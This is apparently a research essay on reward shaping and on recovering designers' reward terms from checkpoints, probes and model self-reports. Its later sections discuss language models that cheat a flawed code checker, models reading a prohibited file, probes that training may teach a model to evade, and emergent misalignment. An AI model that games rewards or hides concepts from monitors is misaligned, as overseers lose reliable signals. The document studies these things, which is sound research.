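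The bonus can still change individual updates. Suppose the robot trains with p = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, starts from θ = 0, and uses no baseline. Without the bonus, taking the short route raises θ by 0.155 and taking the long route lowers it by 0.328. With the bonus, the changes are +0.305 and −0.478. The average change is about −0.087 in both cases. But if the robot takes the short route first, its probability of taking that route again rises to 54% without the bonus and 58% with it.

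An analyst who knew the route, the learning rate, and the weights before and after that update could divide 0.305 by the gradient of 0.5 to get a return of 0.61. The penalty and the reward at G account for only 0.31 of that, so the remaining 0.3 must come from something else. This evidence disappears if the algorithm subtracts an accurate prediction of the shaped return. It also disappears under GRPO, because the extra 0.3 raises each score and the group average by the same amount.

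### How a baseline can change where training ends

Two baselines with the same expected gradient can lead training to different policies. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after unlikely actions. In one test, an agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They trained it with two baselines, one 0.5 above the baseline that minimizes noise and one 0.5 below it, which make the updates equally noisy. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled on the option with a reward of 0.7.

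A low baseline makes most actions seem better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) notes preliminary evidence that baselines may help more by reducing committal behavior than by reducing noise.

The robot's bonus raises every return from S by 0.3, which has the same effect as lowering the baseline by 0.3. Without an accurate critic, the bonus could therefore make the robot commit to a route sooner, and sometimes to the wrong one. Chung and colleagues saw a severe case of this in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With their lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. They prove that an agent using ordinary policy gradients eventually learns the better of two options, but in their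 experiments it could stay stuck near the worse one.

A single robot that settled on the wrong route would be poor evidence of a bonus, because bad luck can lead to the same result. An analyst would need many training runs to see a difference in how often robots settled on that route with and without a bonus.

### Time limits and inaccurate critics

The baseline argument requires Φ to be zero wherever an episode ends. Designers often stop episodes after a fixed number of moves, H, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that the shaped return then keeps the term γ^H Φ(s_H). The agent can influence its final state, s_H, so this term can change which policy is best.

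Suppose the robot's episodes end after four moves. The long route then stops one move short of G and misses the reward there, but it still collects bonuses worth 0.234. The short route is worth 0.81 − p without the bonus and 1.11 − p with it. The long route is therefore better when the penalty p exceeds 0.81 without the bonus, or 0.876 with it. If p is 0.85, an optimal robot takes the short route with the bonus and the long route without it.

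Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the cutoff. But *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, this gives every failed episode the same return, so the agent gets no credit for ending closer to the goal. Designers might instead accept a changed policy in exchange for faster learning. They can also forget the correction, which Bahrpeyma says they have to impose explicitly when the system learns its own potential.

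A correct adjustment can also hinder training. Forbes and colleagues tried a method that adds an exploration bonus during the episode and cancels it all with a penalty on the last step. Because of discounting, this penalty grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can be very long, agents trained this way never scored a point.

Critics can also let the bonus affect training. Many algorithms do not wait for the full return, but bootstrap, which means that they use the critic's prediction in place of the rewards still to come. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

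δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Schulman and colleagues combine these estimates over later steps, weighting the estimate l steps ahead by (γλ)^l. With λ = 1, the result is the full return minus a baseline, so the bonus doesn't change the expected update even if the critic is wrong. With λ below 1, an inaccurate critic biases the update.

For example, suppose p is 0.1, which makes the short route better, and the untrained critic outputs 0 everywhere. With λ = 0, the estimated advantages at S are the immediate rewards. Without the bonus, they are −0.1 for the step into W and 0 for the long route, so training first moves the robot away from W. With the bonus, they are 0.02 and −0.06, so training first moves it toward W. The difference would fade as the critic became accurate, but copies of the early weights would show it.

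### The bonus as a starting point

For Q-learning, the method used to train Q-networks, potential-based shaping is equivalent to a particular choice of starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners. The first receives the bonus. The second receives no bonus, but each of its initial Q-values is higher than the first learner's by Φ(s). Each update moves a Q-value in proportion to an error, which for the first learner is

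r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_a' Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

and for the second is

r + γ max_a' [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Q stands for the first learner's values in both lines. Multiplying out the second line gives the first, so if the learners have the same experiences, their values always change by the same amount, and the second learner's stay exactly Φ(s) higher. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, any rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values gives both learners the same action probabilities. Nearly all the usual rules depend only on these differences, including taking the best action with occasional random moves.

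*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the requirement of identical experiences unrealistically strict. But two learners that store Q-values in a table will have the same experiences if they have the same action probabilities and random draws. The equivalence is harder to apply to a neural network, where designers cannot easily set each state's starting value separately.

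Someone who watched every move of the robot's training could not tell whether its designers had added the progress bonus or chosen the matching initial values, but someone who saw its Q-values could. If the values of the learner with the bonus all start at 0, the other learner's start at −0.3 in S. At the end of training, accurate values for both routes are still 0.3 higher for the learner with the bonus.

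The speed of learning is also an unreliable sign of shaping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a potential equal to the optimal expected return from each state, which is as informative as a potential can be. How much this potential helped still depended on the initial Q-values. An agent that learned slowly could therefore have had an excellent progress bonus.

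### Advice that fades out

Designers can also use a bonus early in training and then remove it. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) wanted to let people advise an agent by rewarding any behavior they liked, without changing the optimal policy. An earlier method tried to do this by learning a potential from the advice. Its inventors claimed that starting the potential at zero guaranteed invariance, but Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. When they rewarded an agent for moving away from the goal in a four-cell grid, the earlier method did not converge to the optimal policy. A corrected version did, but it slowed learning even when the advice was good.

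Their own method keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone, and learns a second set of values, H, from the advice. When acting greedily, it chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. In the small grid, the agent found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. Good advice sped up learning there, in a 20 × 20 grid and in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart.

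If training reaches an optimal policy, the final agent's behavior may not show that it ever received advice. Earlier versions would show that the agent preferred the advised actions and how quickly that preference faded. In the small grid, the researchers used C = 50 for good advice and C = 5 for bad advice, so the rate of fading could indicate how much designers trusted the advice.

In harder tasks, removing a bonus can have lasting effects. Forbes and colleagues adapted the method to an exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and reduced the bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. They had not learned an optimal policy, even though the bonus did not change which policies were optimal.

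### Recovering a reward from successive policies

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer a reward from the changes between policies. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as entering W or reaching G, and that the agent follows the gradient of its expected return. Then

θ_{t+1} − θ_t = α_t ∇ψ(θ_t) ω

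where ω is the list of reward weights and ψ(θ) is the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. The matrix ∇ψ(θ_t) shows how those amounts would change with each of the policy's weights. The observer looks for the ω that makes the two sides agree as closely as possible over m updates, by minimizing

Σ_t ‖(θ_{t+1} − θ_t) − α_t ∇ψ(θ_t) ω‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which has a unique solution with an exact formula if the features affect the updates in sufficiently different ways.

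With a reward of 1 at G, a penalty of p and θ = 0, the robot's expected update to θ is 0.25 × (0.1539 − p). A penalty of 1 changes θ by about −0.21, and a penalty of 5 by about −1.21. A single average update can therefore distinguish two penalties that a thousand runs of the finished entropy-regularized robot could not.

This method cannot detect the progress bonus. The bonus has a discounted total of 0.3 on both routes, so its column in ∇ψ is zero and any weight on it fits equally well. The method also cannot distinguish a penalty of 0.81 from a termination rule, because both produce identical updates. An observer who watched the training episodes could, because about half of the early episodes enter W and would stop there under the termination rule. Ramponi and colleagues make a similar point about a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would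 avoid.

The first test used a grid world with five regions, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer could recover these weights from a single update when it knew the policy's weights and had enough episodes to estimate the gradient well. With only five episodes per policy, it needed several updates. In a second test, the observer estimated the policies from their actions, and the method also worked on agents that did not use policy gradients, including a Q-learner. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes that each policy improves on the last, failed on the policy-gradient agent.

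Ramponi and colleagues also tested their method on two simulated robots, a reaching arm called Reacher and a one-legged robot called Hopper. The observer saw the second half of 20 learning steps, and the researchers then trained a new agent on the reward the observer had inferred. The inferred reward worked well for both robots, although training was slower on Reacher. The earlier method failed on Hopper. The comparison is uneven because the researchers gave their own method a short list of suitable features, while the earlier method had to fit a neural network.

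An observer who does not know the learning rate can recover only the relative sizes of the reward weights from the equation, since doubling ω and halving every α_t gives the same updates. For example, the observer could learn that a penalty was half the reward at G, but not whether the designers set these to 0.5 and 1 or to 5 and 10.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network, so they don't need a list of features. Their observer sees only states and actions. It groups episodes from nearby points in training, fits one policy to each group, and trains the reward network to explain the changes between successive policies. In a 7 × 7 grid, they divided 5,000 episodes into 333 groups. The inferred reward identified the goal and the states on the best path, and a new policy trained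 on it scored 57.8 on average under the true reward, against 57.5 for the original agent. The first 50 groups were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward.

For this method to work, the observer has to know the learning rate and see every state and action. The researchers also assumed that it knew part of the policy network's design. When they gave the observer's policy network 32 hidden units instead of the agent's 16, the score fell to 46.9. Their update formula also multiplies each action's gradient by the next reward instead of the whole return, which makes individual rewards easier to recover than in standard policy-gradient training.

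### Who has the earlier weights

Someone with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) can therefore infer more than someone with only the final policy. The final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates, and very different training runs can produce the same sum. With a small learning rate and no entropy regularization, the robot needs about 14 times as many updates to reach a given θ with p = 0.5 as with p = 5. The final θ would be the same, but checkpoints with update numbers would show the difference in speed.

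The policy normally has less information than either observer, because it computes actions from its current weights and inputs and has no access to its earlier weights or the number of updates. A language model that could open the checkpoints might do the calculation, but only by the same method as an analyst.

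## Probing trained agents for traces of reward shaping

An analyst who has the finished network but no checkpoints can still examine its activations, the numbers its internal layers produce for a given input. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from those activations.

Suppose the designers replace the one-weight robot with a network of several layers that works in a building with hundreds of cells. An analyst wants to know whether this network keeps track of the distance to G. The analyst runs it on many cells, records the activations h(s) of one layer, and fits the formula

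ĉ(s) = w · h(s) + b

to the true number of moves, c(s). Only w and b change during the fitting, while the robot's own weights stay fixed. The analyst then tests the formula on cells left out of the fitting. A common score is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average of c. The score is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

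A high score shows that the distance is decodable, meaning that someone can calculate it from the activations. It doesn't show that the robot uses the distance to choose its moves. It also doesn't show that the progress bonus caused the robot to encode the distance, since any robot that finds its way to G probably has a use for it.

A probe can't show whether a single network encodes the penalty size p, because p never varies within that network. A probe that ignored the activations and always output 0.5 would be right about p at every cell. The analyst has to either probe for something that differs between inputs, such as whether a cell carries a penalty, or compare many networks trained with different penalties.

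### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. If the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can calculate anything that follows from the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language network, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, used wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do this only by memorizing the tag for each word. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

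A linear probe, like the formula above, correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The probes scored almost the same on the real tags, so only the control task showed how much more the second could memorize. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

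Researchers still use this check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as a baseline for probe accuracy. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a random task measures only the probe. The activations identify each word, so they help with the random task too. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although another test had suggested the opposite.

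A control works better when it targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on language models to predict which internal states from step-by-step reasoning would help the model recover an answer. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls. An analyst looking for penalized cells could similarly shuffle the labels among cells at the same distance from G.

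### Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

An analyst can test whether the robot uses a decodable feature by editing that feature in its activations and watching its behavior. If the robot relies on the feature, the edit should change its moves in a predictable way, while an equally large edit in a random direction should not.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, ran this test on small networks that learned to steer hidden machines. The agent sees a string of symbols and chooses some of them itself. It earns 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In one task the string has to end in 101, so a good agent needs to remember how much of that ending is already in place. Probes could read the machine's state well from agents trained on this task, but editing the agents' representation of that state had mixed effects. Across five training runs,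 the agent switched to the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, against 4% to 7% for random edits. In two of the runs, the targeted edits worked no better than random ones.

Allchin had also trained seven policies with an extra objective of predicting the hidden state. Editing the state in those policies produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. The effect of a decodable state on a policy's actions can therefore vary widely between networks. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the edit may have missed a second copy of the information in the network.

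This test is especially useful when a policy shares layers with a critic, because information about returns may be decodable from those layers even if the policy ignores it.

### Probing for human feedback

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) was an early attempt to find a reward signal inside trained models. For one task, the researchers trained three small language models, each with at most 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the sum of the ratings of the words in a text, divided by five and kept within limits. The ratings came from a list of words that human annotators had scored from −4 to +4, so the researchers could check how many of these scores a probe recovered.

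They selected the five layers that training had changed most and made their activations easier to interpret with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a list of mostly inactive features. They then took sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" or "awful", and used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to estimate how strongly the model had learned to favor "great". Finally, they trained a probe to predict these estimates and compared its predictions with the annotators' ratings.

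The probes predicted exact values poorly. For the best of the three models, the rank correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.093, so the probe put only about 55 of every 100 pairs of words in the right order. For the other two, the correlation was not statistically significant. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although the annotators rated it 2.7. The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words correctly. It isn't clear how both results can hold, since a probe that gets most signs right should also rank most positive words above most negative ones.

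Marks and colleagues also trained models to be helpful and harmless, or to be toxic, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward function. On these models, the probes classified text as favored or disfavored with at least 99.8% accuracy. But a model learns to distinguish toxic from polite text during its original training, so a probe might do as well on the model before any feedback. They didn't report that comparison. Their baseline for the film reviews was an untrained probe, which shows whether training the probe helped but doesn't measure the effect of feedback on the model.

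The researchers also switched off features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the film-review task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and it didn't change in the third. This suggests that some of the features affected the reward, but it doesn't show that feedback had created them.

More recent work includes better controls. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems with an automatic checker that sometimes accepted wrong solutions. They looked for three directions in the activations, tracking a model's assessment of whether a solution was correct, whether the checker would accept it, and how a wrong solution could pass. The direction for acceptance scored 0.90 on new examples (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while controls with shuffled labels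 stayed near chance. Removing all three directions reduced cheating by 26 percentage points and lowered coding accuracy only from 0.61 to 0.59.

The labels came from other models' scores of what the model wrote about each solution, so the probes predicted the model's own assessment rather than the checker's code. Still, information about what earns reward belongs to the second level of designer knowledge, and here it affected behavior. To test how this information depended on the reward, Beigi and colleagues copied one partly trained model and continued training the copies with different rewards. They tracked how often a copy, when questioned, recognized that a wrong solution would pass and explained why. With random rewards, the rate fell from 0.74 to about 0.15. With a correct checker, it stayed near 0.73, even though cheating almost disappeared.

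A probe is less useful as evidence once designers train against it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a model that could solve number puzzles honestly or by looking in a prohibited file. The researchers reduced the reward by a penalty based on a probe-like reading of the model's activations, and the model stopped looking in the file within about ten updates. If the same probe detects nothing after such training, the model may have lost the concept or may now encode it in a form the probe misses.

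### Differences before and after fine-tuning

An analyst who also has the original model can subtract its activations from those of the trained one, which removes whatever both models share. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 33 language models that other kinds of training had changed in narrow ways. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word in a game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

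They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They then translated this average into words, and also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With this addition, for example, a model that had learned false facts about baking gave cake recipes in answer to unrelated requests.

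To measure how informative the differences were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With the differences and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences identified it in 39%. The first agent gave a correct detailed description in 30% of cases, and the second in 1%.

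Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every fine-tuning text was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its error by always representing that subject. When they replaced this part of the activations with the original model's, error on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models they tested, and error on ordinary text fell in two. Mixing in unrelated text during fine-tuning greatly weakened the traces. Broad training of the kind that produces chat assistants left little or no trace.

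All 33 models learned from example texts, so these results do not show that reward leaves similar traces. Traces from reward may be weaker. In supervised fine-tuning, each text pushes the model toward the subject all the texts share. In a method such as GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero, so pushes on anything all the responses share tend to cancel. If a language model plans the robot's trips and every plan mentions the building, training strengthens the difference between plans for the two routes rather than the idea of the building. A penalty on W might then produce a preference for one route, but not a general bias toward the topics of people or offices.

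Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, similarly say that reinforcement learning mainly changes a model's style of behavior, not the facts it retains. Their audit plants documents in the training data and rewards an unusual style whenever one of them appears. If the model later responds to such a document in that style, the auditor has evidence that the developer trained on it. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with a reference checkpoint to find out which prompts it was trained on. The traces should be faint for prompts that the model could already handle. Both methods look for evidence of training data, so neither would show which penalties the designers had set.

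### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The most likely false positive is a concept that the agent would have learned without shaping. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and other board games, is a good example. It started with random weights and learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network learned to predict the result of each game and the moves that a search program selected. The designers didn't add bonuses for good positions.

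In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for concepts that people use. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written a formula for judging positions, with terms such as king safety, threats and piece mobility. Someone who wanted to shape a chess agent's reward could use almost the same list. Once training was well under way, a linear probe on the middle layers predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A second training run gave very similar results.

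McGrath and colleagues tested every version of the network on the same positions from human games, so changes in AlphaZero's own play could not affect the scores. As controls, they also trained probes on random targets and on the raw description of the board. A simple count of each side's pieces could already be decoded from the raw description, whereas other concepts became easier to decode as training went on. The researchers caution that their probes measure only correlation, so the network may represent something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself.

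AlphaZero learned to represent king safety and mobility although its designers rewarded only the results of games, because these concepts help to predict who wins. Finding them in an unfamiliar chess network therefore wouldn't show that its designers had rewarded them. Similarly, a delivery robot might learn to represent W because W lies on the short route. A better sign of shaping would be a concept that is useful only for earning the reward that the designers added.

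Probes can also miss knowledge that a network has. Some human concepts were hard to find in AlphaZero, and McGrath and colleagues note that their linear probes could overlook information that the network spreads across the board. Analysts can probe only for concepts they think of, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, found features in its games that do not appear in human games. If probes find no knowledge of the designers in a restricted system, that is therefore weak evidence that the system has none.

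### Training matched agents

To isolate the effect of a shaping term, researchers would need agents that differ only in that term. They would give each group the same network design, starting weights, environment and amount of training, then test all the agents on the same observations.

Suppose we add a red light to the two-route building. The robot passes it on the way to S, and the light is on in half of all episodes. The robot can no longer see the light when it reaches S, but its network has a memory. The light doesn't affect the task, so without shaping, the short route is better whether the light was on or off, and the robot has no reason to remember it.

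In one group, the designers add a penalty of 0.5 for entering W, but only if the red light was on, because that is when people are at work. The short route is worth 0.31 if the light was on and 0.81 if it was off, compared with 0.6561 for the long route. A robot that remembers the light can choose the better route and earn about 0.733 on average. One that forgets does best by always taking the long route. This group is the positive control, since a probe that cannot detect whether the light was on here is probably too weak to be useful.

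The negative control is a potential-based bonus that also depends on the light, such as the earlier progress bonus with its potential doubled after a red light. Every return from S then rises by 0.6 if the light was on and by 0.3 if it was off. Since both routes gain the same amount, the short route stays best, and remembering the light still doesn't help the policy choose a route. It does help a critic predict returns, because the correct prediction for the short route is 1.41 if the light was on and 1.11 if it was off. If the critic shares layers with the policy, the light should become decodable in the policy too.

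These are the results that the theory suggests, assuming that training goes well:

| Added to the reward | Can a probe at S tell whether the light was on? | Does editing that memory change the route? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only as well as chance memory allows | No |
| Potential-based bonus, separate critic | About as well as with no added term | No |
| Potential-based bonus, shared critic | Better than with no added term | Probably not, but it should change the critic's prediction |
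| Penalty on W after a red light | Much better than with no added term | Yes |

A network may remember recent inputs for no particular reason, so the building also needs a blue light that never affects any reward. The effect of a term on memory is then

E = (R_term − B_term) − (R_none − B_none)

where R and B are a probe's accuracy on the red and blue lights, in agents trained with the term and in agents trained without it. Suppose the probe scores 95% on red and 60% on blue in the penalized robots, and 62% and 60% in the others. Then E is 35 − 2 = 33 percentage points. The blue light is a control task built into the environment, so it measures the network's incidental memory as well as the probe's ability to memorize.

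Researchers would have to repeat the whole comparison with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the random choices in training, because even ten thousand observations from one pair of robots are evidence about only that pair. If the reward term had no effect, each pair would differ in the expected direction about half the time, so five out of five pairs would do so by chance in about one in 32 experiments.

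Testing a single probe on several agents is harder, because networks with different starting weights usually store the same information in different places. Researchers can train a new probe for each agent and compare the scores. Or they can give a group of agents the same starting weights, fit one probe to some of them, and test it on the rest. They could also vary the penalty within such a group to test whether a probe can decode its size. The original building can serve as a check, because with normalized advantages and the same random draws, penalties of 0.5 and 5 produce exactly the same weights there, so a probe that seemed to tell them apart would be fitting noise.

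Nobody appears to have published this full experiment. Allchin came close, using five seeds, probes for a hidden state and a potential-based bonus, but did not train a group with a penalty. The results show why the bonus has to depend on something irrelevant to the task. In one task, the agent earned a reward if a string contained an even number of 1s. Allchin based the potential on the best achievable chance of success from each state. A probe beat a fixed guess about the state by 1 to 20 percentage points in four training setups without the bonus, and by 30 points with it. The bonus helped the agent learn a state it needed for the task, so a researcher who used this bonus as a negative control would have found an apparent trace of shaping that could just reflect better learning.

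Other studies each include different parts of the design. Devidze trained agents with several shaping methods and with none, but compared their task performance rather than what their networks contained. Beigi and colleagues started their copies from identical weights, but changed the entire reward instead of one term. Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Allchin, an independent researcher, trained networks of about 63,000 parameters on 153 randomly generated machines, with five seeds for each.

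## Whether a policy can use or report what its training reward left in it

In the red-light experiment, probing and editing could show that the penalized robots remember the light and use it to choose a route. But neither test would show that a robot can infer anything about its designers, such as that they expect people to be in W when the light is on.

Training can leave a trace in the weights that has no effect on behavior, like the progress bonus in a Q-network's outputs. A trace can also affect behavior without giving the system any information about a designer, like the penalty's effect on the one-weight policy.

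### What a system needs to infer a designer

Let H be the hypothesis that the designers worry about people in W, and let e be the evidence that training discouraged trips through W. A system that reasoned correctly would update its odds on H by Bayes' rule:

P(H | e) / P(not H | e) = [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

Suppose a language model that plans the robot's trips initially gives H a probability of 10%. It thinks that worried designers would discourage trips through W 90% of the time, and other designers 5% of the time. The evidence then multiplies the odds of H by 18, from 1:9 to 2:1, which raises its probability to about 67%.

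The language model has estimates like these because it has read about designers, offices and safety rules. A network trained from scratch on cell positions has no such estimates, and no concept of a designer for H to refer to. More training in the same simulator probably wouldn't produce one, because the concept wouldn't help the robot reach G. If the simulator contained moving people, the network might learn to predict them, but it would do so mainly from its observations, and it would still have little use for the concept of someone outside the simulator who chose the penalties.

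A reward-blind language model has difficulty obtaining the evidence e because it has no record of its training. It may propose the long route without any sign that it once preferred the short one, so it would have to recover e from its own weights.

### Facts that no training example states

Developers who want to keep a fact from a language model could delete every document that states it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still infer the fact from hints scattered across other documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337", with about 5,000 examples for each place. City 50337 was Paris, but no example said so, and the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one.

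The researchers then asked ten fine-tuned models new questions without any distances in the prompt. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the other options came from neighboring countries. The food question required combining the hidden location with existing knowledge of the world.

Another of their tests is closer to inferring a penalty from many noisy updates. Models learned to predict flips of biased coins, and the researchers then asked them whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing these with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single example could give the answer. The models' answers were not very accurate, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, the probabilities they gave were enough to tell which coin the model had trained on.

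When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, and did not allow step-by-step reasoning, it did worse. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training rather than when asked.

Performance also fell when the hidden fact had no name. In one test, each model learned from the inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions and identified them poorly, though better than the baseline. A shaping term usually resembles this case, because a planner's prompts don't name the reward function. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so that judgment may not hold for newer models.

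These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, in which every example included the correct output. A reward for accurate distances would also favor weights that encode a city's position, but it would provide only a score for each guess. The experiments do not show whether a model trained with such a reward could name the city.

### Models that describe their own behavior

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of behavior, such as risk-seeking or risk-averse choices, and then asked the models about themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) notes that the models could report these tendencies with significant accuracy, although the training examples never described them.

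Plunkett and colleagues extended the test to numerical preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of the same kind, such as two condos or two refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without stating the weights.

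The researchers had the models make new choices and estimated their learned weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the training choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01. Because the weights were random, general knowledge about condos could not explain the difference. Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

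A model may report its behavior accurately without having examined how it makes decisions. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks may also train it to describe itself as a risk-taker. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes this explanation more plausible. It found that a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that adding a single fixed vector to a model's activations recovered the full effect. One change to the network could therefore alter both what a model does and what it says about itself.

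These self-descriptions can change with further training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data known to make models broadly misaligned, then on data known to reverse the change. The misaligned models rated themselves significantly more harmful than both the original and the realigned models did.

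*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more skeptical and argues that language models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic. Training models to predict a bias in their own answers made their predictions far more accurate, but it also changed the bias. Comparing those predictions with the models' old behavior therefore overstated their self-knowledge.

### The same rule taught by examples and by reward

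In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) directly compared supervised training with reward. He trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another learned through GRPO, with a reward equal to the fraction of the five ingredients that each recipe left out. Neither version's training prompts mentioned the rule.

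The model trained with reward was worse at reporting the rule, although Agarwal had expected it to be better because it had to work out what the reward depended on.

| Test on 100 new dishes | Untrained model | Trained on examples | Trained with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Names at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
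| Number of the five it lists as ones it avoids | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one after reading that training taught it to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The untrained model had no rule to report, so its scores in the last two rows must come from guessing. The trained models scored lower, probably because naming butter as an ingredient to avoid means writing a word that training had discouraged. Agarwal similarly concludes that the reward taught the model to suppress certain words in any context, rather than to follow a rule about its own cooking. So a model that scored low here may still have had usable information about the reward.

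Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the 900 training recipes did not improve the reporting score. Agarwal also tried rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients in its own recipes and including them when it described a chef's, but the model ended up using them almost everywhere. He reports that the model's answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than a probe did. But about 81% of the recipes in that test contained garlic, which is hard to reconcile with the model having learned the rule.

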